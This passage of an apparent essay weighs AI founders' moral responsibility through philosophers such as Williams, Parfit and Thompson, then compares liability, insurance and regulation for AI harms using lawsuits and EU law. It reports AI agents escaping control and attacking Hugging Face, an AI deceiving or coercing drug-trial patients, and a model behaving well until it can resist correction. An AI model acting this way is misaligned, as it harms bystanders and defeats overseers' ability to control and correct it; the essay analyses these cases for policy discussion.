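People can only estimate what the world would be like without Anthropic, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer. OpenAI's founders also believed that theirs would be the responsible company. The same reasoning has helped produce two frontier companies, which should make people suspicious when the next founder uses it.

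### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says that if George refuses, the research will continue anyway and the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

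A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks that answer is wrong. Utilitarians hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself. Williams replies that this leaves out the rival, who is responsible for acting on his own intentions. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams argues that George loses his integrity if he must drop that commitment whenever other people's plans change which act has the best consequences.

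So a founder is still responsible for what they build, even if a competitor is more reckless. But Williams's point about integrity applies less well to Amodei, who joined the field in 2014 because he wanted AI to speed up medical research. It fits a safety researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but takes a job at Anthropic so that someone less careful doesn't get it.

Another of Williams's examples gives Anthropic a stronger defence. Jim, a traveller in a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, but not that this is obvious. If Anthropic prevents much greater harm by taking a smaller risk, its founders may be in Jim's position. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the prisoners are begging him to accept, whereas Amodei can only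 estimate what would happen otherwise, and most of the people at risk have never asked him to act.

Williams also dismisses the idea that George's choice would set a precedent, because George isn't a public figure. Amodei is one, and when someone who openly fears a catastrophe builds AI anyway, others who share that fear may conclude that it is acceptable for them too.

### Glover: "It makes no difference"

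Jonathan Glover defends the kind of thinking that Williams attacks. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he accepts that if an act makes no difference, its consequences give no reason to avoid it. But he thinks people are too quick to conclude that their acts make no difference. His main example is again a scientist considering work on chemical weapons.

The scientist would give up more useful research by taking the job. He would also make the job look more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion, and he could no longer campaign against such weapons without seeming a hypocrite. If he refuses on principle, he slightly changes what scientists think acceptable, whereas another candidate who failed to get the job would only have complained about the shortage of posts. Glover concedes that these effects might be tiny for an obscure scientist with a family to feed,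 but they would be large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell.

The founders of frontier companies are much closer to Russell. If Amodei closed Anthropic and explained why, governments would pay attention. That might do more good than another year of careful work, or people might forget within a month while Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI. Nobody knows which would happen, but his choice would very likely make some difference.

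Glover also describes "spirals", effects that feed on themselves. When people sell a falling currency, its value drops further and more people sell. A company that joins the AI race can similarly make the others hurry, which may bring in more investors and more companies. Spirals can also do good, and Amodei's argument depends on one in which each company's safety practices push the others to improve theirs.

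Glover argues that people who cause a harm together are each to blame for a share of it, even if no victim could notice what any one of them did. This would count against a founder who says that one company adds very little to the danger. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover applies this argument only to harms that come by degrees. Extinction is all or nothing, but society's time to prepare for it shrinks by degrees, and every company that speeds up progress takes away some of that time.

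This doesn't commit Glover to telling founders to quit. He distrusts people who avoid doing wrong themselves when others suffer as a result. He also judges acts separately from the people who do them. People can admire a founder who resigns on principle and still think the resignation did harm, or believe Amodei is sincere and still think he should stop.

### Parfit: harms that people cause together

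The replaceability argument is harder to defend when several founders use it at once. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two people who shoot a man at the same time. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, so Parfit rejects the idea that only the effects of a single act matter. An act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

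Parfit defines the set as the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully, and Y, who wanted him dead anyway, kills him painlessly first. By this definition, X and Y have killed him together. But if Y kills the man only because he is already dying, and does so to save somebody else's life, Parfit thinks Y does the right thing and X alone is the murderer.

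Much therefore depends on whether a founder would still build if his rivals stopped. If he would, he belongs to the group that causes the harm. He may not belong to it if he builds only because a disaster is already coming and he actually makes it less bad.

Two companies can't easily both excuse themselves by saying that the other would have built the technology anyway. If each is racing only because the other is, either could end the race by stopping where the other could see it.

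Amodei gives several reasons for not stopping. One, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, depends on there being rivals. He also writes that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. These two reasons would still apply if every rival stopped, so his defence rests partly on AI being worth the risk. That position is respectable, but it is separate from the argument that others would build AI anyway, and people who bear the risk may value the benefits differently.

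Parfit adds that a person who could have persuaded a group to do something better together ought to have done so, even if they did the best they could alone. By this standard, Amodei's call for a slowdown counts in his favour, and founders who cite their competitors as an excuse but never ask them to stop do worse.

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* gives an example that fits companies that fail to slow down. Two workers must each press a button to prevent an explosion, and each independently decides not to. Neither could have prevented it alone, yet both seem responsible. If one button had been jammed, the other worker would not be responsible for the explosion. A founder who says that rivals will never slow down is treating them like the jammed button. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said in September that they supported a slowdown,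 so that comparison may not hold.

Parfit's argument about small chances applies even to founders who think the danger is remote. A nuclear engineer must not ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a part will fail and cause a catastrophe, because with many parts in many reactors running every day, one will eventually fail. AI companies run thousands of agents, so they can expect failures that are very rare in any single run.

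### Many hands, and machines that learn

Founders don't build models alone, which makes it hard to say how much blame each person deserves. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that no one seems responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. She also warned that people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let companies own software without answering for the harm it does.

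OpenAI had this problem before the Hugging Face attack. One team knew about the agents' message board, but senior leaders did not understand its significance.

Thompson holds individuals responsible if what they did or failed to do helped to cause the outcome, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse clears one person, it also clears whoever would have replaced them, and so on until nobody is responsible.

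He is more open to the defence that someone else would have done worse. According to Wikisum's summary of the 1980 article, his example is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep out a worse successor. Anthropic's defence is of the same kind, and this kind of defence depends on evidence about what the successor would have done.

Thompson gives little weight to "I had no choice", which usually means that a person disliked the choices available. A founder who believes he can't leave the race can still pay for monitoring. An executive can also be to blame for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson also blames people who know of a dangerous flaw in an organisation and could fix it, but don't. A founder can therefore be at fault for running a company in which warnings don't reach the right people,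 even if he never saw the warnings himself.

Thompson accepts that the faults of all the individuals may add up to less than the harm. He proposes naming people in advance who must watch for flaws and answer for missing them. He wants them to be both independent and well informed, but people who learn a lot about an organisation from inside tend to grow dependent on it. The same worry applies to embedded evaluators. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer little for it and often cut the inquiry short. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are more optimistic about finding individuals to hold responsible, and call general claims that nobody is responsible for a joint act "too quick".

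People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they assume that person could predict what it would do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that it would be wrong to hold the maker of a machine that learns responsible, because the maker can't predict what it will do. This difficulty would remain even if one person built a model alone. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

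Frontier models fit his description, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But a maker can often predict that a machine will do something unexpected without knowing what it will be. If a man kept a tiger in his flat and it bit someone, people would blame him even though he didn't know whom it would bite.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) reply that there are several responsibility gaps with different causes. It may be hard to find someone who is to blame, who can explain what happened, who must answer to the public, or who feels obliged to prevent the harm. They want engineers to design each system so that it responds to people's reasons and someone in charge understands it well enough to answer for it. A company that can't yet do this for a powerful model can choose not to use it, which is a more realistic option than Matthias allowed.

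### A founder who predicted the harm

A founder who has publicly predicted a harm can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. If Anthropic's own agents built the botnet that Amodei warned of in September, he might not have known which flaw they would use or which networks they would attack. But he had described the kind of disaster in advance, which is enough to make it foreseeable by Thompson's standard.

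He could still argue that his precautions were reasonable. A surgeon knows that some patients will die on the operating table and doesn't deserve blame for every death. But the surgeon's patients have agreed to the operation, whereas the public doesn't consent to a risk just by being warned about it.

Founders gain little by saying nothing, because ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who avoided finding out. OpenAI's account of the July attack is public, so a founder who still calls such attacks impossible will have to explain why he ignored it. Warning people at least helps them prepare, and a founder deserves some credit for doing so.

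Predicting a harm also removes the excuse only for that kind of harm. Someone who warned about extinction did not necessarily foresee every injury a chatbot might cause.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled persuading himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and he never meant the Allies to drop it.

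In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat was shocked, he recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rotblat Account*, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He stayed, unhappily, because he feared the Germans might find a shortcut, according to an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat: A Man of Conscience in the Nuclear Age*. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

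Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb. The reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

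Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because Germany might be building a bomb, and he left when he learned it wasn't. Many of the others found a new reason to stay. Rotblat's reason also gave him a clear way to tell when to leave. Amodei has promised to stop if AI can't be built safely, but it is harder to tell when that condition has been met.

The comparison fails in other ways. Germany had given up on building a bomb, but Anthropic's rivals are still developing AI. Rotblat was one of many scientists and his departure did not stop the bomb, whereas a founder can stop an entire company. A bomb is useful only for threatening or killing people, but AI models also do a great deal of good. And AI models can cause harm by misinterpreting their instructions, a risk that bombs don't pose.

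Rotblat was closer to an employee such as Jacob Coxon than to a founder, but he couldn't explain himself in public as Coxon did. Security officials had compiled a file that falsely described him as a spy. Even after conceding that it was worthless, they forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. His resignation therefore couldn't influence his colleagues at the time in the way Glover would have hoped. Forty years later, he said he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

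### What founders, employees, investors and users owe

People who help build or fund AI don't all owe the same thing. Someone with more control can prevent more harm, someone with more knowledge has less excuse, and someone who profits from putting others at risk owes them more in return.

| | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Decide what the company builds and how fast | See internal tests and incidents | Great wealth and influence | Hold back models they can't make safe, and say in advance what would make them stop |
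| Employees | Control their own work, and have more power as a group | Often know a model's faults best | High pay, often with shares | Report dangers, refuse reckless work and leave if nothing changes |
| Investors | Can set conditions before paying, but may have few votes afterwards | Rely mostly on what the company discloses | A share of the profits | Ask about safety and refuse to fund recklessness |
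| Users | Control only their own use | Usually know little | A useful product | Avoid misuse and prefer safer products where they can tell |

There are large differences within each row. A senior safety researcher can influence a release and has seen the evidence, while a new recruit may know only one small part of the model. Employees as a group probably have more power than most of them realise. If Amodei is right that companies change their practices after losing a few recruits to Anthropic, they should also respond when staff refuse to do certain work.

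People who buy Anthropic's shares will have much less control, because its founders keep a majority of the vote on most matters. Early backers of a new company can insist on safety conditions before it has the money to grow, so they bear more responsibility than someone who later buys a few shares through a pension fund.

A person who pays $20 a month for Claude provides about one 280-millionth of Anthropic's recent quarterly revenue. By Glover's reasoning, that share is small but not zero. But the subscriber can't inspect a training run, and it would be unfair to expect much more of them than sensible use.

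Many people who have never used AI are also at risk. They don't control the AI companies or share in the profits, and founders owe them more than a warning.

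## Can liability do the work of regulation?

When a company hurts people who never agreed to the risk, the usual legal remedy is to make it pay them. David Sacks relies on this remedy to keep AI companies careful without new rules. Liability works fairly well when a chatbot injures one user, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because a company that could never pay for the damage has too little reason to prevent it.

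### How a lawsuit can prevent an accident

Liability compensates people after an injury, but it can also prevent injuries, since a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to avoid them. Suppose a chatbot company expects to lose ten lawsuits a year at $5 million each, and better safeguards would prevent eight of them. It should be willing to spend up to $40 million a year on those safeguards, without the government having to tell it which ones to buy.

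The strength of this incentive depends on what a victim must prove. Under negligence law, the victim has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. That is hard when even the developers can't fully explain why a model did something. Strict liability requires no such proof. It also gives the company a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to demand, and to consider whether it should release the product at all.

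### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard comparison of liability with regulation imposed before harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

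Liability works better than regulation when companies understand a risk better than the government does, because it lets them choose the precautions. Companies have this advantage when a chatbot harms one user. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning, which no regulator could have worked out alone. For a catastrophe, the company still knows its own model best, but governments know more about power grids, disease outbreaks and foreign hackers. Companies can also know less about their own models than outsiders assume. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face.

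Regulation is better than liability when the injurer couldn't pay for all the harm. A frontier company can easily pay one family tens of millions of dollars in compensation, but it couldn't compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

Regulation also works better than liability when injurers are likely to escape a lawsuit. A chatbot keeps a written record of what it told the user, which is strong evidence for a family that finds it, but many families never look, and others can't tell whether the chatbot made any difference. Nobody could sue if AI killed everyone, and after a smaller catastrophe, investigators might be unable to trace a botnet to a particular model, especially if the developer had published the weights and anyone could have altered them.

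Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody has been hurt, while regulators inspect careful and careless companies alike. This saving matters for chatbots, which thousands of firms build into their products, but much less for catastrophic risk, because only a few companies train frontier models, and inspecting all of them would cost very little compared with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

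So three of the four factors favour regulation for catastrophic risk, and the fourth, knowledge, is mixed. Shavell concluded that governments should directly restrict activities with serious hazards to health or the environment, though he didn't think regulators would get the restrictions exactly right. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he assumed that regulators lack perfect information and that some injurers avoid being sued or can't pay in full. Under those assumptions, neither system is always better, and society generally gains from using both.

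### A $50 billion company and a $500 billion disaster

An example with invented figures illustrates the problem of payment. A company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. It could halve that chance by installing a safeguard that costs $2 billion a year.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.5% | |
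| Expected harm to society | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Expected payment by the company | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

Society would gain from the safeguard, because it prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm for $2 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the safeguard saves it only $0.25 billion a year. A company that cares only about money will decline the safeguard. Strict liability wouldn't change that decision, because the company already expects to pay everything it has if the harm occurs.

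The company would buy the safeguard only if it had at least $400 billion to lose, since half of one percent of that is $2 billion. Some frontier companies are now that large. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. A company that size could lose the full $500 billion, so liability would give it a good reason to buy the safeguard. This supports Sacks's argument as it applies to the largest companies and a disaster of the kind Amodei describes.

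It helps victims less. Much of a frontier company's value is profit that investors expect in the future, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. Shareholders would lose that value, which is enough to deter them, but victims couldn't collect it. The incentive weakens again for larger disasters. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy more than $12 trillion by the end of 2024, far more than any AI company is worth.

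### Compulsory insurance

A government could require AI companies to insure themselves against the harm they might cause, as most countries do with drivers. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be about $5 billion a year without the safeguard and $2.5 billion with it. The company would install the safeguard to get the lower premium, provided the insurer could check that it worked. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

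No insurer could credibly promise $500 billion. Insurers worldwide paid roughly $140 billion for all natural disasters in 2024. With a smaller policy of $100 billion, the company and its insurer together could lose $150 billion, and the safeguard would save them only $0.75 billion a year. The company would need $350 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself.

Insurers would also struggle to set a price, since there are no past AI catastrophes to base it on. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

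Nuclear power shows what can happen when governments require insurance anyway. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must insure each plant, now for about $500 million, and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves up to roughly $16 billion. Congress made the industry insurable partly by capping what operators owe at that amount, and relied on licensing and inspection to prevent accidents that would exceed it.

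### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been much larger. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Here, they would make the company pay for the risk it had been imposing on everyone, before a catastrophe happened and while the company still had money.

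He imagines a company that tells an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them. But a system that treats people this way to finish a task might do something far worse if it were more capable, and ordinary damages would not account for that risk.

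Suppose the same invented company also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss that does $1 billion of harm and has the same cause as the disaster. A full disaster, which has a 1% chance each year, would leave $450 billion of harm unpaid, or an expected $4.5 billion a year. To recover this through near misses, a court would add $45 billion to the damages for each one. If the safeguard halves the chance of both events, it now saves the company about $2.55 billion a year, so the company buys it.

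Weil also wants strict liability for frontier AI. In an essay for Noema, he compares developing it with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities to which American courts already apply strict liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he faults current law for requiring victims to prove negligence and rarely allowing courts to award punitive damages. He is very confident in this description of the law but admits that his remedies are much more controversial.

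The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If they were half as common in the example, a court would have to add $90 billion each time, which is more than the company is worth. Weil concedes that liability can deter large disasters only when smaller, more likely incidents are associated with them. That leaves out the danger that worries Yudkowsky most, a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

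A company might also prevent the near misses and leave the disaster as likely as before. Suppose a filter costing $0.5 billion a year stopped the $1 billion accidents and did nothing else. It would spare the company $4.6 billion a year in expected damages, so the company would buy the filter instead of the safeguard, and society would lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil accepts this problem and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is the right test, but to apply it, judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

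American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and in the example the ratio is 45 to 1. A legislature might avoid this limit by setting the sum in a statute as a charge for creating risk, but it would then be doing much of a regulator's work.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. He is right about the problem, but his remedy needs near misses that resemble the disaster and courts willing to put a price on that disaster. A regulator, by contrast, could require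 the $2 billion safeguard after reading the company's own tests.

### Garcia and Raine

The lawsuits so far are mostly about harm to individual users, where liability should work best.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company that runs the chatbot service Character.AI in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with its chatbots. She said the company had designed a dangerous product and failed to warn families about it. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired them. The company replied that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

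In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also allowed Garcia's product-liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The product-liability ruling mattered because American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. But the decision was one trial judge's ruling on whether a case could continue, so other courts don't have to follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with families in several other states, and did not publish the terms.

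Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. They later added that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before he died. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that he had been at risk before he used it. No reported ruling has decided which side is right. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have since brought many of the private suits against OpenAI together in one proceeding.

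Lawsuits against OpenAI are harder to win when the victim never used ChatGPT. A woman is suing the company in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. An AI catastrophe would also mostly injure bystanders, so rulings on this defence could matter well beyond chatbots.

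Courts can sometimes act before an injury. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and the judge ordered the company to keep it blocked (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The court could act because she knew who was in danger and from whom, which nobody knows before a botnet spreads.

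There is some evidence that the suits have changed what companies do. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Raine's parents sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still running. The companies also faced angry legislators, regulators and reporters, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Still, Sacks would predict these changes, which came without a new federal law, though after the deaths.

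### The suits by US states

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public, which partly solves the problem of victims who never go to court. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its claims include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it cites suicides, the Florida State shooting and the collection of children's data. Florida consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large for a product with millions of users in the state.

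On 28 September Florida went further and asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that the attorney general thinks OpenAI cannot regulate its own technology. Such an order would in effect be prior regulation, but a county judge without a regulator's staff would have to decide which guardrails were good enough, and the order would bind only one company.

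Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that the company called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence or suicide. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also cite the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that all the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Dislike of new federal rules therefore hasn't stopped members of Trump's party from suing.

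OpenAI says it protects young people better than many competitors do, and that it wants states to adopt policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a fair criticism of lawsuits, because a suit disciplines only the company a state chooses to sue, while a rule also covers its competitors.

Liability payments could be substantial. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. That is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

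California's suit against OpenAI comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. The state sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a category that once mainly covered things like blocked roads and foul smells. California has used public nuisance law against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

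This is roughly the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but the remedies are much weaker than his. The main statute California relies on allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so even 100,000 violations would cost at most $250 million. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, which could matter more than the fine. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a large state with legal powers to demand documents has struggled to learn what happened, and an ordinary victim would find it harder.

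### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models. In 2025, the FTC had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

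The FTC is using its old power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can order the company to change how it works and fine it for disobeying. Such orders often last 20 years and require regular outside checks. The inquiry could therefore end in something like regulation for two companies, although the administration says no new regulation is necessary. So far, the FTC has not publicly charged either company.

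### When a founder can be sued in person

A company's owners are normally not liable for its debts. If Anthropic went bankrupt after a disaster, its founders would lose their shares but not their other personal assets. Under American law, however, an executive who personally directs or takes part in wrongful conduct can be liable for the harm, even while acting for the company. Courts can also hold owners liable for a company's debts when they have used the company as a sham, but this is rare for a large business with real assets.

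Running a company does not by itself make a founder personally liable for the harm it does. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Mark Zuckerberg was personally responsible for hiding the dangers of Meta's products from young users, because the plaintiffs had not shown that he personally directed the concealment. Florida seems to have written its complaint against Sam Altman to avoid this problem. The complaint alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and that he personally chose which features went into production.

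| Case | Founders sued | Result for the founders |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | Settled in January 2026, with no ruling on whether they were liable |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Altman | No reported ruling on his liability |
| Soelberg family's federal suit against OpenAI | Altman | In April 2026 a judge refused to halt the case |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Altman | In September 2026 a judge sent the case back to state court |
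| California's suit against OpenAI | None | |

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them. The judge let Garcia gather evidence on that question, and the case settled before it went further. The Soelberg case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI and Altman argued that it duplicated a suit on behalf of the mother, but the judge disagreed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) describes a ruling in Florida's case about which court should hear the claims. None of these decisions requires a founder to pay anyone.

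Even a founder who loses a lawsuit may not pay much personally, because companies buy insurance for their executives and often promise to cover their legal costs. When Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over the 737 MAX, the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Criminal penalties are harder to insure against. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. However, an investigation of a company may not lead to a founder's conviction.

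Personal liability would be most useful where the company can't pay. A founder with billions in other assets would then have more to lose, though still far less than a catastrophe would cost. But personal liability could also make founders avoid learning about dangers, since they are easier to sue if they knew. Lawmakers would therefore have to penalise deliberate ignorance too.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

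European law will soon be more favorable to injured users. EU countries must apply the new Product Liability Directive to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985, which also imposed strict liability. The EU also has the AI Act, which regulates some AI before it causes harm, so Constantin is only half right that Europe chose liability over approval, as Sacks prefers.

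The new directive lists software as a product. An explanatory passage includes AI systems by name, whether people run the software on their own device or over the internet. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The explanatory passage also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a company might argue that a chatbot's advice is information, much as Character Technologies argued that it was speech.

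A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls its product through updates remains responsible for defects that arise later. This rule suits AI models, which companies change often.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

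- Once the victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

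The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could help companies whose models behave in ways nobody understands.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would owe compensation if the agent injured someone, but not if it made a bad trade.

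The directive wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and Hugging Face is a company. Most of the agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market, which is a complete defence. The same defence would apply to much of what Amodei fears, since a model can escape from a laboratory before anyone sells it. The directive doesn't cap what a company owes, but it doesn't require insurance, so the $50 billion company would still decline the safeguard.

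A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people and businesses suing over a developer's fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed demand for such a law with this year's incidents, including harm done during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the centrist groups that support the Commission's president disagree about bringing it back. One Green member argued for stricter rules by saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

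### Bills that would change what developers owe

American lawmakers have proposed both expanding and reducing liability for AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, as Judge Conway did in one case, and let victims, states and the federal government sue over defective designs and missing warnings.

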